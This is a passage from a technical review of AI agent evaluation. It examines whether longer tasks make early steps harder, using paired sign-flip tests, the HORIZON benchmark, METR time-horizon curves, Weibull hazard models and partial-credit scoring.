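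| Instance | Correct at length 24 | Correct at length 48 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| E | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Total | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | +8 |

The paired sign-flip test asks how easily chance could produce this total:

1. Subtract the long count from the short count for each instance and add up the differences. The total is 8 runs out of 40, or 20 percentage points.
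2. Assume that length makes no difference to any instance. For instance A, a difference of −2 would then have been just as likely as +2.
3. List every combination of plus and minus signs for the five differences. There are 2⁵ = 32, all equally likely under the assumption.
4. Count the combinations with a total of at least 8. There are two, the actual one and the one in which D also has a plus sign.
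5. Divide 2 by 32. Chance would produce a gap this large 6.25% of the time.

Five instances are too few for strong evidence. Even if the agent had done worse on all five, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 32, or about 3%. For 100 instances there are too many combinations to list, so Zhao drew 20,000 at random.

The test makes no assumption about how much the instances vary in difficulty, but all runs must be independent, including runs of the same instance at different lengths. To make independence plausible, Zhao shuffled the requests for both lengths into one batch. The evaluator must also choose the checkpoint and the direction of the expected effect before seeing any results.

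### Why pairing shows more than separate groups

Suppose the same ten counts had come from ten different instances, five at each length. Ten counts can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and 48 of these give a gap of at least 8. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance therefore rises from 6% to 19%, because the easier instances might have happened to be in the short group. Pairing removes this possibility by comparing each instance with itself at both lengths.

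Pairs can also reveal changes that group averages hide. Imagine that lengthening the task lowers success from 90% to 60% on half the instances and raises it from 60% to 90% on the other half. Both groups would contain the same mix of success rates, so no amount of data from separate groups would show the change. The sign-flip test on the total would miss it too, because the gains and losses cancel. But with *K* successes at the short length and *K*′ at the long length, out of *n* runs each, the evaluator can calculate

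*K*(*K* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) + *K*′(*K*′ − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) − 2*KK*′/*n*²

for each instance and average the results. This estimates the mean squared change in the success rate with chance variation removed. Its true value is zero only if no instance changes, and here it would be 0.09.

A large average effect can still be detected when each length is tested on a separate group of instances. Zhao repeatedly split the instances in half and used a different length for each half. The effect was significant at the 5% level in all 200 splits of one experiment and 76% of the splits of another. A benchmark with only one length per instance could therefore test the prefix assumption if its tasks had comparable beginnings and it recorded whether each run was still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

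### The four experiments

Each experiment used 100 new instances, with eight runs at each length. Three experiments tested Qwen3-8B and one tested gpt-oss-20b, both open-weight reasoning models.

| Experiment | Lengths | Accuracy lost on the shared steps (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication: Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
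| Replication: Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Decomposition: Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model: gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs at length 24 but in only 573 of 800 at length 48. It did worse on the long version of 65 instances, better on 17 and equally well on 18. Zhao doubled the lengths for gpt-oss-20b because that model got the first 24 steps right in every calibration run at length 48. It then did worse on the long version of 85 instances and better on only six.

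Zhao preregistered all four experiments, writing down the design and analysis before seeing the results. The paired comparison was a main test in three of them and part of the main test in the decomposition. Zhao didn't deposit the plans with an outside registry, so readers have to rely on the project's own records to confirm that the plans came before the results.

The measured effect of lengthening a task depends heavily on which step is scored. In the replication with recommended settings, the two versions were level at step 6 and only 2 points apart at step 18, but 12.8 points apart at step 24. An evaluator who had scored only step 6 might have concluded that the prefix assumption was true. Among runs that were correct through step 18, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% at the end of the short task and 13.4% in the middle of the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, the loss began earlier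 relative to the end of the short task, with a failure rate on steps 25 to 30 of 1.6% in the 48-step task and 7.2% in the 96-step one.

### Longer lists or more requested steps

The long version has longer lists in the prompt and also asks for more answers. To separate the effects of these changes, Zhao added two intermediate versions, both with an extra sentence telling the model to output only the first 24 values. One had short lists, and the other had long lists, so the model saw 48 entries but had to use only 24. Moving from the short task to the long one through these versions divides the total loss into three parts, one for each step.

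| Change to the prompt | Accuracy lost, Qwen3-8B (points) | Accuracy lost, gpt-oss-20b (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Double the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Ask for twice as many steps and remove the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

A negative number means accuracy rose. For gpt-oss-20b, where the sentence named the first 48 values, the parts add up to 31.6 because of rounding.

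For Qwen3-8B, longer lists account for most of the loss. Asking for more steps had no clear effect in this experiment, although the replication had found a small loss of 3.7 points. The last change also removes the sentence, which could hide part of the effect of asking for more steps. If the sentence raises accuracy by 3.3 points regardless of list length, asking for more steps would have raised accuracy by 2 points, which is compatible with no effect.

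Longer lists account for only about half of the loss for gpt-oss-20b, and asking for more steps clearly hurt its performance. Some of the loss came from runs without a usable answer, which counted as failures and made up 69 of the 800 runs at the longest length. When Zhao dropped such runs from every version, the total loss was still 27.0 points, of which 8.2 came from asking for more steps.

The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than the thousands that usually raise concerns about long contexts. The model may have found it harder to pick out the 22nd entry, for example, from a longer list. It also wrote 1.42 times as much with the longer lists, and could have made errors in the extra reasoning. Zhao looked for wrong answers that would have been correct if the model had used a neighbouring entry. On steps 19 to 24, 11 of 14 first errors in the short task and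 74 of 100 in the long one fitted this pattern, so such slips seem to make up a similar share of first errors at both lengths. Many of the matches may be coincidences, because the answers were limited to single digits.

The experiments show that making a task longer can make its early steps harder, but Qwen3-8B's performance fell mostly because the input was larger, not because there was more work to do. To measure sustained work, an evaluator should keep the input constant while changing the number of steps.

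### Restarting from a correct midpoint

The later steps were harder too. If the second half of a chain were no harder than the first, an instance with a probability *p* of passing step 24 should reach step 48 with a probability of at least *p*². In the decomposition experiment, Qwen3-8B's success rate at step 48 was about 60 percentage points below the average of *p*². For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, the gap was 13 points. This comparison uses two checkpoints from the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

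Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value of *x*₂₄. The failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as for the first 24 steps of an ordinary short task. So the calculations in the second half were no harder in themselves.

The restart shortened the lists and removed the model's reasoning about steps 1 to 24, and either change could have improved the results. Supplying the correct value doesn't explain the improvement, because the failure rates for the full chain already excluded runs with an earlier mistake. An evaluator could separate the effect of list length from that of the earlier reasoning by restarting with the original 48-entry lists and asking only for the second half.

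Peng and colleagues describe a similar comparison for coding agents in ChainSWE, which has agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Average accuracy was 58.9% per bug when each repair started from correct code and 36.5% when agents built on their own earlier changes. Unlike Zhao's failure rates, the lower figure includes the effects of earlier mistakes, so it doesn't show that length alone made the repairs harder.

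### Calculations that don't depend on one another

Zhao also tested whether dependence between steps makes the loss worse. In another version, the model received the same 24 or 48 calculations with every number written out, so it didn't need any earlier answer or list. Doubling the number of calculations reduced accuracy on the first 24 by 3.6 points, compared with 9.5 points for the chain. The unrelated questions in the grouping experiments interfered with one another similarly.

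Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points more on the chain than on the independent calculations. But the failure rate on the independent calculations rose from about 0.1% to 3.7%, a much larger relative increase than on the chain. When Zhao compared log-odds, which reflect relative changes in the odds of success, the effect was larger for the independent calculations. Zhao hadn't preregistered what to conclude if the two scales disagreed, and called the result inconclusive.

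Choosing one scale wouldn't settle the question either, because the chain also requires the model to look up numbers in a list. A fairer comparison would give the model the previous values but keep the lists.

As the task doubled in length, the model wrote fewer tokens per step for the independent calculations (from 54 to 48) but more for the chain (from 144 to 195). Shorter thinking might therefore explain some of the loss on the independent calculations, but it is less likely to explain the loss on the chain. These are averages over the whole output, so the model could still have spent less effort on some steps.

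### Lengthening agent tasks with HORIZON

Zhao's models only did arithmetic in a prompt. Wang and colleagues' HORIZON benchmark lengthens tasks in which agents use websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. A task's intrinsic horizon, *H**, is the minimum number of actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an *H** of 8.

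HORIZON also defines compositional depth, *s*, as the number of nested sub-goals or conditional branches. A task of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of 3, while a purely sequential task has a depth of 1. Wang and colleagues raise *s* in two ways, both of which increase *H**. Depth extension inserts steps that even an ideal agent can't skip. Breadth extension combines separate tasks into one whose *H** is the sum of their horizons plus any actions needed to coordinate them.

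| Domain | Type of extension | Range of *s* | Success as *s* increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Breadth | 1 to 4 | Collapses very early |
| Operating systems | Depth | 1 to 8 | Moderate until later levels |
| Databases | Depth | 1 to 8 | Moderate until later levels |
| Robot arms | Breadth | 1 to 5 | Falls steeply from the start |

The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, on more than 700 tasks and collected over 3,100 runs. For the website and operating-system tasks, they extended only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. In every domain, success dropped sharply over a certain range of task lengths instead of declining evenly with each extension. After the drop, the two models scored about equally badly in every domain except the robot tasks.

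The robot tasks have the most detailed figures. As tasks grew longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4%, and Claude-4-Sonnet's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. Ordinary accumulation of errors can't account for these drops. Even with five sub-tasks, the most in this domain, the independence prediction based on the shortest tasks is 68% for GPT-5-mini and 83% for Claude-4-Sonnet. The success rates are rough, since they seem to come from only nine tasks at each level, but the gap is far too large for the small sample alone to explain.

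The longer tasks probably failed because the plans were harder to write, or because a movement went wrong and the agent couldn't revise its plan. Long-running work is an unlikely cause, because the agent had to write the whole plan before the robot moved and so had no history of actions to lose track of.

### Whether depth adds length or complexity

HORIZON uses *s* in two senses. Five unrelated tasks done one after another have a depth of 1 under its definition, because they involve no nesting or branches, but an *s* of 5 under its construction. A fall in success as *s* rises could therefore reflect more work or more complicated work.

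The type of work added also differs between domains. In the operating-system tasks, an extension usually adds one or two permission checks, such as making a file read-only and confirming this before making it writable. These steps are similar, so the extension mostly adds length. Database extensions may add two or three filtering operations, and Wang and colleagues say these tasks range from simple queries to ones that join several tables and have nested sub-goals. The more complex queries would be harder even as standalone tasks.

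More actions may not mean a longer interaction. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* tested terminal tasks from six other datasets by telling agents how many turns they had and stopping them at the limit. Of the solved tasks that earlier projects had generated automatically, 94% needed at most three turns. In many, the agent wrote all its commands in the first turn and never read any output. A chain of eight permission changes could also fit into one script, so it would count as long by *H** even though the agent would seldom have to look at a result before deciding what to do.

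Wang and colleagues tried to make the levels comparable by including in each level all the tasks from the level below, plus some longer ones. For this reason, they consider comparisons between neighbouring levels controlled. But the added tasks don't have to begin with the same steps as the shorter ones, and depth extension can insert new steps anywhere. HORIZON therefore gives good evidence of how far these agents got in each domain, but it can't show that task length caused them to fail.

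Other benchmarks have the same problem. In one environment of *UltraHorizon* (2025), agents run experiments to discover hidden rules, and GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4 with one rule to 5.62 with five. The paper attributes the decline to the difficulty of sustaining reasoning and memory over a long task, not of working out individual rules. But having to tell five rules apart may make the task harder even in a short session.

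Designs that control length and difficulty separately are more informative. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) sets the horizon by the number of hidden slots an agent must fill, from 1 to 17, and adjusts difficulty through a "decoy budget". Scores fall as either increases. The separation may be incomplete, because adding slots also turns an independent decision into a chain of reasoning. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* comes closer to changing length alone, using agent tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning structures but different numbers of actions.

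Peng and colleagues propose a factorial design for coding tasks. An evaluator would combine short or long chains of dependent stages with easy or hard individual stages, while matching the number of stages and the agent's measured success on each stage. If success then fell only in the long chains, differences in stage difficulty would be unlikely to explain the drop.

### Finding agent tasks with comparable beginnings

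*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tests agents on workflows of 4, 8 and 16 stages. To keep earlier mistakes from affecting the results, it measures whether the agent chooses the right action when all the previous stages are correct. An untrained small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had accuracies of 42.5%, 36.9% and 35.9% at the three lengths. These averages include later stages, where more documents have accumulated, and the paper notes that its design doesn't separate the effect of those documents from the effect of length. If the workflows began identically, comparing accuracy on only the first four stages of each would test whether making a task longer changes performance on its first steps.

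However, agents don't always do the parts of a task in the same order. In one of HORIZON's website runs, the agent had to report what customers said about a brush from Sephora and find the totals of two orders. It was already on the shop's website but left to look for Sephora, then repeatedly tried to load an address that didn't work. Asking only about the brush would show whether the other questions contributed to this mistake. But another run might look up the orders first, so the evaluator would have to score the brush answer whenever the agent gave it, rather than after a fixed number of actions.

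*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* introduces tasks with several segments, which the agent receives one at a time in the same software environment. This keeps the beginning identical, but if the agent doesn't know that more segments are coming, they can't affect how it does the first segment. An evaluator could compare this setup with a version that gives all the instructions at the start. Any difference in the first segment would then come from the longer instructions or from knowing about the later work.

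Zhao's results come from two models and one family of synthetic tasks without tools. Even with the same settings, Qwen3-8B's failure rate on the last six steps of the short task was 1.8% with one set of instances and 5.4% with another. It is an open question whether ordinary agent tasks of different lengths have comparable beginnings.

The short and long versions of the Lisbon trip have different correct answers at the first checkpoint, so comparing them would be invalid. The €520 flights are correct if the agent only has to book flights, but wrong if the hotel has to fit the same budget. The test works only when later sub-tasks don't change what the agent should have done earlier, as in a batch of unrelated expense claims or a chain whose later steps use earlier results but add no requirements to them.

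## What success rates on whole tasks can and cannot show

Most agent benchmarks record only whether an agent completed each task. They have no fixed checkpoints and no short and long versions of the same task, so an evaluator who wants to study the effect of length has to compare short tasks with different, longer ones. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure based on such comparisons. Several researchers have used it to study whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

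### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names. In another, which takes a person eight hours, the agent has to make a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster.

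Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each agent then made about eight runs of every task, and METR fitted a curve to each agent's results. It gives the probability of success on a task of length *t*:

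*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half, and *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. An agent with an *h* of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1 would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones. The calculation does not use the agent's own working time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

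The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer two hours.

### Horizons in late 2026

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. The tasks then started to become too easy for the newest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to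 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the range. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

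Estimated lengths are less reliable than measured ones, and they were already common in the older set. METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks because human times were missing or invalid. Cotra notes that this happened more often with long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

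The choice of tasks probably matters more than the choice of statistical method. In a research note, METR (2026) calls it the most important source of uncertainty, because only about 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and the types of task common at a given length strongly influenced the result.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord proposed that the curve falls because an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, however far it has already got. If this hazard is constant, success declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

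This is the earlier formula *p*^*t*, with *p* now the chance of getting through one minute of human work instead of one step. The length at a chosen success rate *s* is again ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322). For example, an agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three equal periods has a 51% chance of getting through all three (0.8³). By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

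If the hazard (the risk of failure at each moment of a task) is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord took this model's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many sub-tasks, that an agent must succeed at all of them, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Even then, agents seem to have been getting better at recovering. In the samples of failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

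A constant hazard predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of 4 to 6. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data that Ord used, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. Human results departed further from the prediction. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length.

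### Revisions towards a declining hazard

Later analyses replaced the exponential with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

*S*(*t*) is the success rate at length *t*, and *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if the shape *κ* is 1, rises during the task if *κ* is above 1, and falls if *κ* is below 1. Zhao reports that Fergus Hamilton, in a January 2026 blog post, found a *κ* of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If *κ* is 0.7, the hazard falls by about 19% each time the elapsed time doubles. In February, Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates probably "systematically decline as the task goes on".

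These fits and METR's wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons are largely the same finding. On a Weibull curve, a 50% horizon four times as long as the 80% horizon requires a shape parameter of 0.82, and one six times as long requires 0.63, close to Hamilton's range. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | METR's curve, *β* = 1 |
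|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 65% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 11% |

The curves differ most on tasks several times longer than the horizon. Few tasks are that long relative to a recent model's horizon, and their human completion times are the most likely to be guesses. But even perfect data on tasks of every length would not show whether the hazard declines within a task.

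### A falling curve from two kinds of task

METR's curve of success rate against task length compares results at the ends of different tasks, because nobody observes the agent one hour into an eight-hour task. As Ord noted, differences in difficulty between tasks can make a constant hazard rate (the chance of failure per unit of time, given no failure so far) look like a declining one.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The agent then has a constant 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a constant 8.3% chance in each hour of an easy one.

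| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success | Apparent failure rate per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 91.7% | 70.9% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 70.7% | 38.5% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25.2% | 10% |
| 16 hours | 0.0% | 25% | 12.5% | 8% |

The overall failure rate drops from 29% an hour to 8% because the successful runs come increasingly from easy tasks, which account for 65% of the successes at one hour and 99% at eight hours. An evaluator who saw only the overall success rates would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works. The 50% horizon in this example is 2.4 hours and the 80% horizon is 37 minutes. The ratio between them is 3.9, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though the hazard stays constant within each task.

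### What the curve does establish

Zhao worked out which hazards are compatible with a given curve. In his model, each task has a difficulty *Z*, which multiplies its hazard and is the same on every run. The probability of completing task *i*, of length *t*, is

*pᵢ* = exp(−*Zᵢ*(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Now *k* is the shape within a task, while *κ* or *β* describes the curve across tasks. Zhao proved that a Weibull curve with shape *κ* can arise from any *k* equal to or greater than *κ*, and from no smaller value. The same is true of METR's curve with *β* in place of *κ*. This is because mixing hard and easy tasks can make the hazard seem to fall faster or rise more slowly than it does, but can't do the reverse.

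Hamilton's shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 therefore show only that *k* is at least that large, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had a constant hazard but differed widely in difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, below Hamilton's range for leading models.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon gives a quick check on METR's curve. This ratio equals 4^(1/*β*), so if it is four or more, *β* is at most 1 and a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly. A ratio below four would be more informative, because *β* would then exceed 1 and, in Zhao's model, only a rising hazard could produce the curve. Zhao estimated *β* at slightly above 1 for some models, including o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11).

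### What repeated runs add

Running each task several times shows how much tasks differ in difficulty, which the success rate on single runs cannot show. An agent that succeeds on half of its runs might have a 50% chance of completing every task, or it might always complete half of the tasks and never complete the others. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second.

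Zhao uses this to estimate *k*. If runs of the same task are independent, the chance that two of them both succeed is *pᵢ*², or exp(−2*Zᵢ*(*t*/*s*)^*k*). This is also the chance of completing one run of an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. Averaged over all tasks, the rate of double success at length *t* is therefore

*m*₂(*t*) = *S*(2^(1/*k*) × *t*)

Under a constant hazard, two runs of a two-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a four-hour task is to succeed. In the example with hard and easy tasks, both runs of a two-hour task succeed on 6.25% of the hard tasks and 70.7% of the easy ones. The average is 38.5%, the same as the overall success rate on four-hour tasks. An evaluator who repeated runs could therefore have discovered that the hazard was constant.

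Real agents' runs have the same outcome more often than this. METR reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded on half of the runs in the mixed third, two runs would both succeed about 42% of the time. With a *β* of 1, a single run has that success rate on tasks 1.4 times as long as the horizon. Under a constant hazard, the tasks would have to be twice as long as the horizon. This implies a *k* of about 2, which means that the hazard rises in proportion to the time elapsed. This is a rough calculation from one range of task lengths, and it needs several assumptions.

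### The assumption that whole-task scores cannot test

The prefix assumption was false in Zhao's paired experiments. Without this assumption, an evaluator can't interpret *k* as a change within a task.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. The second hour of the longer tasks may be much harder, so that the agent gets through the first hour 90% of the time and, when it does, gets through the second 56% of the time. Or the longer instructions may confuse it from the start, so that the two hours are about equally hard and it gets through the first 70% of the time and, when it does, the second 71% of the time. Both explanations give a success rate of about 50% on the two-hour tasks, so success rates on whole tasks can't show which is correct.

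Zhao proved that this problem is general. If an agent's success rate on each instance would fall as the instance got longer, some model that satisfies the prefix assumption always gives exactly the same whole-task results. Researchers therefore can't distinguish that model from the truth by adding runs or using a better statistical method. A violation that makes early steps harder in longer tasks usually goes unnoticed, because its only visible effect is a steeper fall in success.

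Whole-task results can occasionally refute the assumption. If an agent succeeds more often on longer tasks than on comparable shorter ones, the assumption must be false, because an agent can't finish a task more often than it gets through the beginning. Repeated runs of each instance can also reveal a conflict that average success rates don't show. For example, an agent might always complete half of the 24-step instances and never complete the others, but complete every 48-step instance half of the time. The average is 50% at both lengths. But if the two sets are comparable and their early steps are equally hard, half of the 48-step instances should be impossible for the agent.

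### METR's results reanalysed

Zhao applied the two-run method to METR's public data, which come in an older release of 170 tasks and a newer one of 228. The 95% interval for 1/*k* did not lie entirely above 1 in any of the usable analyses, so he found no evidence of a hazard that declines within tasks. He notes that this doesn't rule one out.

Many models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The table shows how many, out of the models for which an estimate was possible.

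| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people completed against the clock | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

The two releases share 155 tasks, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The separate batches matter because runs that METR launched together might share a technical fault. Their outcomes would then agree for reasons unrelated to the task, which would make the hazard seem to rise. Zhao found no clear sign of such correlation, but his test would have detected a correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

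The result for the newer release disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured times. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or differences in the mix of tasks may explain this, but hasn't confirmed either. The restriction also leaves fewer tasks to estimate from.

All of these results also require that METR's curve has the right form, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, and that any relationship between a task's difficulty and the number of runs it received is the same at every length. Even then, a *k* above 1 could mean either that the agent becomes more likely to fail as it works or that a ten-hour task is more than ten times as hard as a one-hour task from the beginning. In Zhao's experiments, making early steps harder in longer tasks raises the estimate of *k*, which makes the second explanation plausible.

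### Human time and difficulty for AI

So far, the argument has treated human time as a reasonable clock for an agent's progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well it tracks difficulty. They analysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. For model *j* and task *i*, the basic equation is

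log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *αⱼ* − *βθᵢ*

where *αⱼ* is the model's ability, *θᵢ* the task's difficulty and *β* a slope common to all models. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship bend, and also allowed tasks of the same length to differ.

They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

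Success barely falls as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which is a further problem for hazards per minute of human time. The hazard would appear to be close to zero over that range and then to rise. The simpler explanation is that METR's 25-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI as its 3-minute ones. Kwa and colleagues saw a similar abrupt drop in success between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute, and the two groups came from different collections.

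Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. A statistical model with METR's assumptions and independent runs predicts about 60%. This is more evidence that human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular agent. They warn that difficulty may rise unusually slowly or quickly among longer tasks too, which is a reason for caution about the week-long tasks in the November update.

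The horizon is still a good measure of overall progress. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). A model with a longer horizon is more capable on this set of tasks, regardless of why it fails.

### What an evaluator can infer about interaction

An evaluator might use the curve to predict the success rate on longer tasks if their parts were independent. A four-hour task consists of two two-hour halves, so if the halves don't affect each other, success at four hours should be the square of success at two hours. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the overall rate at two hours is 54.5%, which predicts 29.8% at four hours. The actual rate is 38.5%. This gap comes only from squaring an average over easy and hard tasks, but the evaluator would conclude that completing one half improves performance on the other.

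The same mistake can hide a harmful interaction. Suppose the two halves of every four-hour task compete for a shared budget, and this reduces the success rate by 23%, from 38.5% to 29.8%. The result matches the prediction exactly, so the evaluator would conclude there is no interaction.

Whole-task scores alone therefore can't show whether sub-tasks interact, in either direction. They show how often an agent completes a given set of tasks and how that rate varies with task length. With repeated runs, they show how consistently the agent succeeds or fails on the same task. If the curve is steep enough for *β* to exceed 1, and Zhao's other conditions hold, failure risk grows more than proportionally with human time. But harder sub-tasks, longer instructions or interactions could each cause this.

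To find the interaction in the budget example, the evaluator would have to test each half of the four-hour tasks on its own. The agent would complete each half of a hard task 25% of the time and each half of an easy task 84.1% of the time. Multiplying the success rates of the two halves within each task and then averaging across tasks gives 38.5%. The evaluator could then see that the success rate in the full runs is 8.7 points lower.

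## Finding which sub-task or interaction causes the failures

In the budget example, testing each half of the tasks alone showed that full runs fell 8.7 points short of the prediction, but not why. To find the sub-task or combination responsible, an evaluator can score the sub-tasks inside full runs, read the records of failed runs, or replace a sub-task's result with a perfect one and see how much the overall result improves. Only replacement tests a cause directly, but it also takes the most resources, so the other two methods are useful for deciding what to replace.

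### Partial credit inside full runs

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave agents up to 90 minutes of command-line work on each of 46 tasks, such as repairing a program that analyses climate data. When a run ends, a grading program checks each sub-task against the files, outputs and test results that the agent has left behind. It gives sub-task *k* a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*ₖ, and the score for the run is the weighted average:

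*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Across 782 runs by 17 models, 6.4% passed with a score of at least 0.95 and 30.8% scored below 0.05. The other 62.8% earned partial credit. Kimi K2.6 passed none of the tasks but scored 0.94 on one. A pass-or-fail benchmark would have given that run the same score as one in which the agent did nothing.

Partial credit measures how much correct work exists at the end of a run. It differs from a sub-task score measured alone, because in a full run the agent starts each sub-task from a state it created itself, with earlier work in its context and only the remaining time. If the hotel part of the Lisbon trip scores zero, the agent may be bad at booking hotels, or it may have spent too much on flights or run out of time.

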